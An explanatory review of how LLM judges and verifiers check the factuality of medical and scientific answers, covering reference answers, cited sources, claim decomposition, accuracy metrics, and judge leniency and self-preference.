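# Checking the factuality of scientific and medical AI answers with and without a reference

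## What a factuality check compares, and how its accuracy is measured

A factuality check tests whether a statement is true. When a language model generates the statement, a second language model, called the judge, now often checks it. Some developers instead use a verifier, a model they built or trained only to compare a statement with a given text. A judge may rely on its own knowledge alone, or it may also receive outside material, such as an expert's answer to the same question, the article that the answer cites, or texts found by a search.

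Models do this work mainly because experts are slow and expensive. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review a study in which three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, or about seven minutes a statement. In another study from the same review, physicians took around ten minutes to grade a summary of a patient's record, while the model judge took 22 seconds.

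The best known of the earlier, cheaper automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a text that a person wrote. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they capture similarity of wording rather than medical correctness. For example, "the drug lowers mortality" and "the drug raises mortality" have opposite meanings but differ in only one word out of four. The paper's search of five databases found 134 studies, from January 2023 to February 2026, that used a language model as the judge in a healthcare task.

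### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the instructions, the material to compare and the required form of the verdict. It can be very short. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about long medical dialogues, the judge receives the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer. It must use only these and return 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, including one that leaves out enough to be wrong.

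With other prompts, the judge gives several scores at once. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge and gives it the question, an expert-verified reference answer, and the model's response. GPT-5.5 scores the response for completeness, agreement with the reference answer, and consistency with established clinical knowledge. The last criterion needs no reference, but because the reference answer is in the same prompt, the score does not show how GPT-5.5 would have judged the response without it.

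A verifier usually receives less. The one in *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) receives one claim, meaning a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and the title and abstract of one article. It returns an explanation and a whole number from −2 (the article clearly refutes the claim) to +2 (the article strongly supports it). A score of 0 covers articles that are irrelevant, insufficient, or about different patients, treatments or measurements from those in the claim. For comparison with other data sets, Jin and colleagues merge the five scores into the three usual verdicts: support, contradict and not enough information. The last verdict leaves open whether the claim is true, since even a true claim gets this verdict when the abstract doesn't address it.

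Claim checking and answer grading began as separate lines of work. FEVER, a 2018 data set, paired claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied this format to science. Its data set, SciFact, holds 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. Annotators rewrote sentences that cite other papers as single checkable claims, without seeing the cited abstracts, and an expert wrote negated versions so that the evidence would contradict some claims. Other annotators then labelled each pair of claim and abstract and marked the sentences that justified a label of support or contradiction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave general answer grading its present name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots,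 and found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Preference is a looser standard than correctness, and with the default prompt GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers in mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, it did so 14 times with that prompt and 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution. The trial was tiny and the model is long out of date, but supplying a reference has been a standard option for judges ever since.

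### One claim under four checks

Reference-free judging uses only the question and the answer, while reference-grounded judging also uses outside material. The kind of material determines what the verdict is about.

| Condition | What the judge reads besides the question and answer | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Nothing | Truth, as far as the judge's own knowledge reaches |
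| Reference answer | An answer accepted as correct, usually an expert's | Agreement with that answer, as a stand-in for truth |
| Cited source | The abstract or article that the answer gives as evidence | Whether that source supports the claim |
| Retrieved evidence | Texts found by search for the purpose of the check | Truth, as far as the search reaches |

The cited-source check measures attribution, which is whether a source supports a claim. Factuality is whether the claim is true by the best available evidence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows some inference. For example, a source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album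 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. Rashkin and colleagues chose not to cover factuality because it would also require a measure of how good the source is. Wadden and colleagues likewise labelled the claims in SciFact against single abstracts, arguing that an overall truth label for a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) note in *DEEPSCIVERIFY* that a reference may be bibliographically valid and still not fit the statement it accompanies, a failure that checking the bibliography will not catch. Jin and colleagues warn against treating a failed citation as a false claim, because a claim may be correct even if its cited source does not support it.

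An example from their training data shows how much attribution and factuality can differ. The claim is that aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplantation more effectively than epsilon-aminocaproic acid. Both drugs slow the breakdown of blood clots. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote the claim from an article in PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, under instructions to write something the article could support. The article's PubMed number (PMID) is 9035431. A search for related work then found PMID 24935303, a study of the records of 1,170 consecutive transplants, in which the patients who received epsilon-aminocaproic acid lost the least blood during surgery. A panel of language models labelled this study a strong contradiction of the claim.

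Suppose a chatbot's answer makes this claim and the judge checks it against the cited source. If the answer cites PMID 9035431, the judge will most likely return "support", since the claim was written to follow from that article. If it cites PMID 24935303, the judge should return "contradict". Both would be correct verdicts on attribution, even though the wording of the claim is identical.

With no reference, the judge has only its own knowledge, and a reader has no text to check the verdict against. The literature behind that knowledge is also divided. *Antifibrinolytics in orthotopic liver transplantation* (2005) found no general consensus on which of these drugs surgeons should use, but said that aprotinin had the most trials behind it and seemed to offer more advantages. A judge could accept the claim if it relies on older reviews like this one, or reject it if it relies on the records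 study.

When the judge has a reference answer, the verdict depends on the expert who wrote it. An expert who relied on the records study would name epsilon-aminocaproic acid as the better drug, and the judge would mark the claim wrong. If the expert wrote only that both drugs reduce bleeding, the judge couldn't tell from the reference which drug is better, but a prompt like the one in *MedLoCoMo* would still require a 0 or a 1.

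Checking an answer against retrieved evidence comes closest to testing whether it is true, provided that the search goes far enough. Here the search could find a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question under fixed rules. Cochrane's *Methods to decrease blood loss and transfusion requirements for liver transplantation*, from 2011, covers 33 randomised trials with 1,913 patients. Eight trials measured how much donor blood patients needed, and patients on aprotinin needed less than the control group. But every trial in the review had a high risk of bias. The review lists the comparisons for which at least two trials reported an outcome, and aprotinin against epsilon-aminocaproic acid is not among them. The reviewers would neither recommend nor rule out any method. Aprotinin had by then left the market, after suspicions that it increased deaths following major heart operations.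 Based on this review, a judge should return "not enough information". A judge whose search ended at the records study would return "contradict", with more confidence than a retrospective study can justify.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by running it on claims that already have correct labels, usually from experts, and counting its errors. Each error is either over-crediting (accepting a wrong answer) or under-crediting (rejecting a right one).

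In this invented example, two judges check the same 100 claims, 20 of which are wrong. Judge A passes every claim, so its accuracy is 80% even though it catches no errors. Judge B flags 15 of the 20 wrong claims and mistakenly flags 12 of the 80 right ones. The measures below treat a wrong claim as the thing to detect.

| Measure | Definition | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that get the correct verdict | 0.80 | 0.83 |
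| Sensitivity, also called recall | Share of wrong claims that the judge flags | 0 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | Share of right claims that the judge passes | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are in fact wrong | undefined | 0.56 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the labels beyond what chance would give | 0 | 0.53 |

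Accuracy barely separates the two judges. Balanced accuracy puts Judge A at 0.5, the expected score of a coin toss, and Judge B well above it. F1 appears to separate them just as well in the table, but only because "wrong" is the positive class. If a study makes "right" the positive class instead, both judges score exactly 8/9, or 0.89, because F1 leaves out the negative cases that the judge classified correctly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call this omission a fatal flaw when both kinds of error matter. Precision has a related weakness, since it falls as wrong answers become rarer even if the judge stays the same.

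Collot and colleagues' case for balanced accuracy starts from what people use judges for, which is mostly to compare models. Let *x* be the true share of wrong claims in a model's answers. The share that the judge reports is

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, Judge B flags 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 27%, of answers as wrong. For a better model that is wrong 10% of the time, it flags 21%, so the true gap of ten points shrinks to six. The gap is multiplied by 0.6, which is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to (J + 1) ÷ 2. Judge A has a J of zero and flags no errors for any model. In 100,000 comparisons simulated by Collot and colleagues, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy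 and 61.7% for F1.

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit every user. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 items were violations. One judge caught 40 of them with no false alarms, and another caught 50 with 20 false alarms. The second judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. A hospital with few people to review flagged answers might reasonably prefer the first, while one that fears missed errors above all would want neither. Reporting both sensitivity and specificity lets readers decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

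With three verdicts instead of two, balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls for support, contradict and not enough information, and chance falls to one third. Macro-F1 computes a score for each verdict and averages them, while micro-F1 pools the counts across verdicts and computes a single score. F1 has a different meaning in the SciFact tradition. *SciFact-Open* (2022), a later version with a wider search, defines the task as finding every abstract that bears on a claim and labelling it correctly. Precision and recall there count pairs of claim and abstract, so a low score can come from a poor search as easily as from poor reading. It therefore makes little sense to compare a SciFact F1 with an F1 for catching wrong answers.

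Cohen's kappa was designed to measure how well two annotators agree. Judge B agrees with the labels on 83% of claims. If it had placed its 27 flags at random, it would have agreed on 63.8% on average. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.83 − 0.638) ÷ (1 − 0.638), or 0.53. When Wadden and colleagues had 232 SciFact pairs labelled a second time, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.75. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and a current judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

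Such figures are hard to compare across data sets because kappa depends on how common errors are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Judge B's kappa would be 0.60 if half of the claims were wrong, but 0.23 if only 4 in 100 were. Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas a test of a judge should compare it with the truth. In medicine that distinction is often hard to keep, because the "truth" in a test set is what experts agreed on. Three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 claim-article pairs for Jin and colleagues, then settled their differences in discussion. Although they had only three verdicts to choose from, their separate labels matched the final ones in just 73, 75 and 78 cases, so a judge's score against such labels is uncertain too.

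Many studies do not compare the judge with experts. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts and the other 36 involved a median of three. They argue that a judge from the same family as the model under test will tend to have the same gaps in its knowledge, and so will pass the errors that this family tends to make. When two such models show high agreement, agreement statistics cannot be used to tell whether both are right or both have missed the same mistake.

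## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. A single verdict on such a sentence has to ignore either the true part or the false part. Most checks of long answers therefore begin with decomposition, which turns the answer into a list of claims. The judge or verifier then gives a verdict on each claim, with or without a reference.

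### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose a chatbot replies to a worried user: "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. An adult who may be having a heart attack should chew 300 mg of aspirin while waiting for the ambulance, unless they are allergic to it. It makes the blood less likely to clot."

Software first splits the reply into its three sentences, then drops whatever nobody could check, such as the opening sentence, which only expresses sympathy. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) also counts remarks such as "I spoke with your doctor" as unverifiable, because no medical library could confirm or refute them. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an order, so it is neither true nor false, but discarding it would remove the part of the answer that a patient is most likely to act on. Huang and colleagues treat such advice as a claim in the wrong form, which the splitter should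 turn into a statement.

A language model then breaks the remaining sentences into claims. The last step is to restore the context each claim needs to make sense by itself. For example, "It makes the blood less likely to clot" becomes "Aspirin makes the blood less likely to clot", since a search for evidence about "it" would find nothing useful. If a sentence applies only to adults, or only to people with a certain illness, every claim taken from it should also include that limit.

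Real systems merge or reorder these steps. Huang and colleagues do most of the work in one prompt, which contains instructions, eight worked examples, and the sentence and its surrounding text. Other systems add steps at the end. For example, the pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites incomplete claims and removes irrelevant or repeated ones.

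### From biographies to medical answers

FActScore made this approach popular. Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence with one piece of information. They scored an answer by the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. They tested the method on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those models are out of date, but people still use the method, for example in the open-source version *OpenFActScore* (2025).

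The score depends on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical answers often don't meet them. For example, the aprotinin studies in the previous section disagree with one another, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of discovery.

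VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extended the method to other kinds of text, including Reddit posts. It extracts only claims it counts as verifiable, and its extraction model is given the surrounding text as well as the sentence. But its definition of a verifiable claim centres on a single event with all the necessary details, which suits a biography better than advice about a rash.

Huang and colleagues built MedScore for free-form medical answers. Their main data set, AskDocsAI, starts from 300 patient questions on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. They told Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to expand each doctor's reply with explanations and sympathetic remarks but not to change the recommendations. The resulting answers read like a chatbot's but are based on a doctor's advice.

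FActScore's prompt, which was designed for biographies, can distort a conditional sentence. In one example from their data, the answer states that if the tests are rare or uncommon, "they" may recommend a specialist who knows such tests better. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini produced three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The answer does not state that the tests are rare or uncommon. The last claim omits the condition, and a reader cannot tell who "they" are.

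Huang and colleagues sorted such faults into types. In the first version of their paper, they labelled every claim that each method extracted from three AskDocsAI answers. One claim can have several faults, so the counts in a column can add up to more than its total.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Unverifiable | 21 | 6 | 0 |
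| Hallucinated (adds to or distorts the sentence) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete (has lost a condition or other detail) | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong structure (an order, for example) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent (unclear "they" or "it") | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 18 | 2 | 0 |

More than four in five of FActScore's claims were invalid. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims were valid, but it found only a third as many valid claims as MedScore. Across all 300 answers, FActScore produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore returned no claims for 14.7% of the answers. Huang and colleagues assume that every answer contains something to check, because each restates a doctor's advice, so they count an empty list as a failure of the splitter. This failure lowers the check's coverage because claims missing from the list are never checked.

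On PUMA, a set of health answers that members of the public wrote on Yahoo, the share of answers from which VeriScore extracted no claims rose to 53.7%, and MedScore's share rose to 10.1%. These figures are harder to interpret because some of the answers may contain nothing to check.

Three answers are a very small sample, and later hand checks of other splitters found far fewer faults. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports on 410 claims from 15 answers about people, science and geography. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 were unclear without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which tested veterinary answers and is therefore closer to medicine, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments, including slight shifts in meaning in five. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average,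 or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

So a splitter with a suitable prompt probably does little harm to an average over many answers, but losing one condition can reverse the verdict on a single answer.

### One sentence, four ways to split it

The aspirin sentence from the invented reply has a condition (a suspected heart attack), a dose (300 mg) and an exception (allergy). It matches standard first-aid advice in Britain. If "heart attack" were replaced with "stroke", the sentence would be dangerous, because some strokes are bleeds in the brain, which aspirin could make worse. Doctors wait for a scan to rule out a bleed before they give aspirin.

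Suppose each sentence appears in an answer with six other claims, all true. The table shows how four ways of splitting change the score if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Way of splitting | Claims from the heart attack sentence | Score with "heart attack" | Score with "stroke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each phrase becomes a claim | The adult is having a heart attack. Adults should chew aspirin. The dose of aspirin is 300 mg. The adult is allergic to aspirin. | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
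| The topic stays, the circumstances go | Aspirin is a treatment for heart attacks. Doctors use a 300 mg dose for heart attacks. Some people are allergic to aspirin. | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Each claim keeps its condition | Adults with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin while they wait for the ambulance, unless allergic. The dose to chew is 300 mg. Adults who are allergic should not take it, even then. | 9/9 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
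| One claim keeps everything | The whole sentence | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Splitting an answer at every phrase can make good advice look false. For example, "An adult having a heart attack should chew 300 mg of aspirin" would become three claims. No source can support the first, that some unnamed adult is having a heart attack. The second, "Adults should chew aspirin", is wrong as a general rule. So is the third, "The dose of aspirin is 300 mg", because many people take far less each day to prevent a heart attack.

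Dropping the circumstances has the opposite effect and makes the dangerous advice look true. Doctors do treat many strokes with aspirin, and 300 mg is a usual dose in Britain once a scan has ruled out a bleed. The error was in when to take it, and the splitter removed that detail. Either careless method gives the sound answer and the dangerous one the same score, and a better judge would not help because the difference is lost before the claims reach the judge.

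Disputes over missing conditions also arise when people do the checking. In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) had two doctoral students in medical fields review 400 medical statements labeled true or false. Many of the labels the students rejected were not specific enough. Some statements, for instance, were true in a narrow context but false as general claims.

A splitter can also change a fact. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how a wrong biography of an actor could score highly if the splitter altered the actor's date of birth, because the judge would then check a date that the biography never gave.

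The last two rows of the table are both faithful to the sentence but give the dangerous answer different scores. *TriQua* (2026) takes an approach close to the last row. It stores a basic fact as a subject, a relation and an object, attaches qualifiers to it, and counts the whole as one claim. This keeps the condition attached to the fact, but a sentence with one serious error then counts as one mistake among seven claims, whereas the finer split counts two among nine. Scores from different splitters are therefore not comparable, even if neither splitter makes errors.

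Both scores also look too high for advice that could kill someone, because every claim counts equally. *VetScore* instead weights claims by risk, so a dangerous error lowers an answer's score more than a trivial one does.

### What the answer leaves out

All the scores so far measure factual precision, the share of stated claims that hold. Factual recall is the share of needed facts that appear in the answer:

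factual precision = stated claims that hold ÷ all stated claims

factual recall = needed facts that the answer contains ÷ all needed facts

Both describe the answer. The precision and recall in the previous section described the judge, and how well it caught wrong claims.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a suspected heart attack, and an expert lists four facts the answer should include: call an ambulance, chew 300 mg of aspirin, don't take it if allergic, and sit down and rest. The reply "Call an ambulance" has a factual precision of 1/1 and a factual recall of 1/4. A model can thus score well on precision by saying little, and can even avoid a low score by not answering. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested, and FActScore leaves such cases out of the average.

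Some omissions matter more than others. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) has a model rate each needed fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and combined into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the needed facts in the answer divided by the total weight of all needed facts. If the four facts above had weights of 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.25, an answer that left out only the last fact would score 2.75/3, or 0.92. An answer that left out only the allergy warning, which has a weight of 1, would score 2/3, or 0.67. Without weights, both would score 0.75.

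Matching an answer to the list of needed facts is hard. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that a needed fact may follow only from several claims taken together, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims. An answer with 13 claims, about the MedScore average, has 8,191 combinations.

Obtaining the list is the harder problem. An expert can write it, or it can be taken from an expert text, as Jung and colleagues do with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Jafari and colleagues build it automatically. They search for documents on the question, extract the facts, merge duplicates and keep the most important ones, so both the list and the results depend on what the search returns. They report in their abstract that models do better on precision than on recall. All six models they tested did so on biographies and on a set of general writing tasks, but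 on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, three had higher recall than precision. These were small or older models, so the figures are more useful for judging the measure than for judging current systems.

Longer answers did not reliably solve the problem either. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for each fact on the list, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. GPT-4o-mini made only 5.2 claims per listed fact but had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and higher precision (38.6%).

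Another method takes less work because it doesn't need the list. In 2024 Wei and colleagues divided the number of supported claims in an answer by a target, the median number of claims that a group of models produced. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle, because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. A count also doesn't show which facts are present, so an answer could meet the target with true remarks about the history of aspirin without mentioning allergy.

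A judge without a reference can check the stated claims one by one from its own knowledge. To find omissions, it must also list from memory the facts the answer should include. If both the list and the answer omit a needed allergy warning, the judge will mark the answer as complete.

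## Judging an answer from the judge model's own knowledge

A reference-free judge relies on what it learned in training, so it can return a verdict on any claim without anyone first writing a reference answer or running a search. The verdict's reliability depends mainly on whether the judge could have answered the question itself.

### From the prompt to the verdict

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt for single grading. They gave the judge a question and one response, and told it to act impartially and identify any mistakes. The judge wrote out its analysis and then ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect", in a fixed format that software could read. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the more correct one. Judges sometimes favour whichever response comes first, so Krumdick and colleagues ran every pair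 in both orders and counted a tie if the choice changed.

Other prompts ask for a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Some add a third verdict, "not sure", for questions the judge cannot settle.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Developers can run the prompt several times, on one model or on several different ones, and use the most common verdict.

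A prompt can also ask the judge to fact-check the answer claim by claim before giving an overall verdict. People do this informally when they paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask whether it is right. Going through the claims may draw the judge's attention to a detail such as a dose. But unless the judge can search, it still relies on its own knowledge, even if its reply reads like the result of research.

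### When the judge could not have answered the question

A judge model that relies on its own knowledge in effect compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it can misjudge the answer when its own would be wrong. Suppose an answer tells someone with a suspected stroke to take aspirin before having a brain scan. A judge that has learned that doctors must first rule out a bleed will flag the advice. A judge that has learned only that aspirin treats strokes will probably pass it, and might also reject a correct answer that says to wait for the scan.

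Krumdick and colleagues tested this directly with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, on business and finance, with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, the chatbot test of Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses, and each received three human labels. Annotators could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and had to mark a response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure.

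Five of the six models then served as judges. They had also answered the questions, so the experts' labels showed which questions each judge could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts for single grading, based on the majority of five runs. "Own" means that the judge first wrote an answer and then used it as the reference.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: expert's | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: expert's |
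|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 on the questions it had failed, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Yi judged poorly even on the questions it could answer, so its scores on the two sets of questions differed little. With the expert's answer in the prompt, all five judges scored at least 0.56 on the questions they had failed.

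In the first row, GPT-4o with the expert's answer had a higher kappa on the questions it failed (0.81) than on those it could answer (0.59), yet its F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. The gap in kappa probably arises because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Pairwise grading avoids this problem because every pair contained one right and one wrong response. With pairwise grading and no reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the rest.

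In pairwise comparisons, writing its own answer first raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. This is expected if a judge already relies on an unwritten answer of its own, since writing that answer out would strengthen its influence whether it is right or wrong. The effect was less consistent in single grading, where Llama and Qwen did somewhat better with their own wrong answers than with no answer to refer to.

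A weak judge with a good reference can outperform a stronger judge without one. In single grading over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when it used the experts' answers as references. GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers as references and 0.47 with no reference. A second, separately written prompt gave almost the same figures. The advantage was smaller in pairwise grading, where Qwen's F1 with the experts' answers was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own answers.

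The design somewhat favours the expert references. The annotators were told to treat the same references as correct when grading, so a judge given a reference saw the text that had guided the labels. To test whether a reference's correctness or its authorship mattered, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave the judges those answers as references instead. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. So roughly two thirds of the gain came from having any correct answer to compare with, though the margins of error are wide.

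Verification matters because references can be wrong. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. In one, a sign error turned a triangle of area 3 into a straight line with area 0. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave the judges wrong references, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the score with no reference.

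### Self-preference

Judges also tend to overrate their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, whatever kind of reference they used. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or had written their own. Using an expert's answer as the reference reduced both the errors and the gap.

Some of this apparent favouritism is probably shared ignorance. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it failed, and those are the questions on which it judges worst. Another model's wrong answers will include some to questions the judge can answer, so even a judge with no bias towards its own style would appear to favour itself.

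When a judge model shares the biases and gaps in knowledge of the model under test, the usual remedy is to use a judge from a different company. This removes any bias toward familiar wording, but it helps with shared gaps in knowledge only if the two models fail on different questions. Models trained on much the same medical literature may fail on the same ones.

### Generous verdicts and crowded scores

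In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) ran experiments in three languages, first assessing what the judges knew about the task, then varying whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to err more by over-crediting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The new verdicts generally matched human annotations on a subset of the answers, so the references seem to have corrected the judges more often than they misled them.

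The 85% is the top of a range, not a general error rate for judges. The number of reversals depends on how many answers are wrong. If a judge passes all 100 answers in a set, checking against a perfect reference would reverse 90 verdicts when 90 answers are wrong, but only 10 when 10 are wrong. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them, which would show where in this range a given task falls.

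Judge models are probably lenient partly because they need a specific objection to reject an answer, but can accept it if they find none. A fluent medical answer with one wrong dose has few other signs of error.

Scores show the same tendency. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 general prompts. Each prompt came with a preferred response and a rejected one, which the judges rated separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred responses often scored above 8, but two of the stronger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8. A developer who treated 7 as a pass would have accepted many of the rejected responses.

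When scores bunch near the top, many of them are equal. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, an equal score in 42.5%, and a lower score in 7.4%. The ten-point scale cut the ties to 27.1%, but Llama then preferred the other response in 11.7% of pairs, so some of the added detail was noise.

Girrbach and colleagues recover finer differences from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score before it prints one. The weighted score is

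*S* = sum over all scores *n* of *n* × *p*(*n*),

where *p*(*n*) is the probability of printing *n*. Suppose a judge would most likely give two answers an 8. For the first answer, the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a weighted score of 8.2. For the second they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 7.8. The printed scores would tie in 42% of runs, but the weighted ones always differ, and they stay the same from run to run.

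Using such probabilities raised average accuracy in picking the preferred response by up to five percentage points. A simpler version scores a response by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. It also separated preferred responses from rejected ones well, but most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so they tracked graded ratings less closely. Both methods make better use of the judge's knowledge, but neither supplies facts that the judge lacks. The data measured general preference, so the gain in catching false medical claims could be larger or smaller.

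### More runs, more judges and "not sure"

Repeating the prompt deals with random variation, which can be large enough to make a single score for a single answer weak evidence. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, the most consistent judges gave their most common score in only 70% to 80% of ten runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar instability across several kinds of writing task, and describes the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

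A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict steadier, but a judge model that has learned something false will tend to repeat the mistake. The kappas in the table above are low even with a majority vote over five runs.

A panel can help more if its members have different gaps in their knowledge, but its usefulness also depends on the voting rule. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty computer programs. The judges often recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with those rates would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

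With judges this lenient, a majority vote can catch fewer invalid outputs than a single judge would. Suppose that 14 judges err independently, and that each flags 25% of invalid outputs and 4% of valid ones. A majority of at least eight would flag an invalid output only 1% of the time. If four flags were enough to reject an output, the panel would catch 48% of invalid outputs and wrongly reject about 0.2% of valid ones. Real judges share many of their errors, so these figures only illustrate why a low threshold suits a lenient panel.

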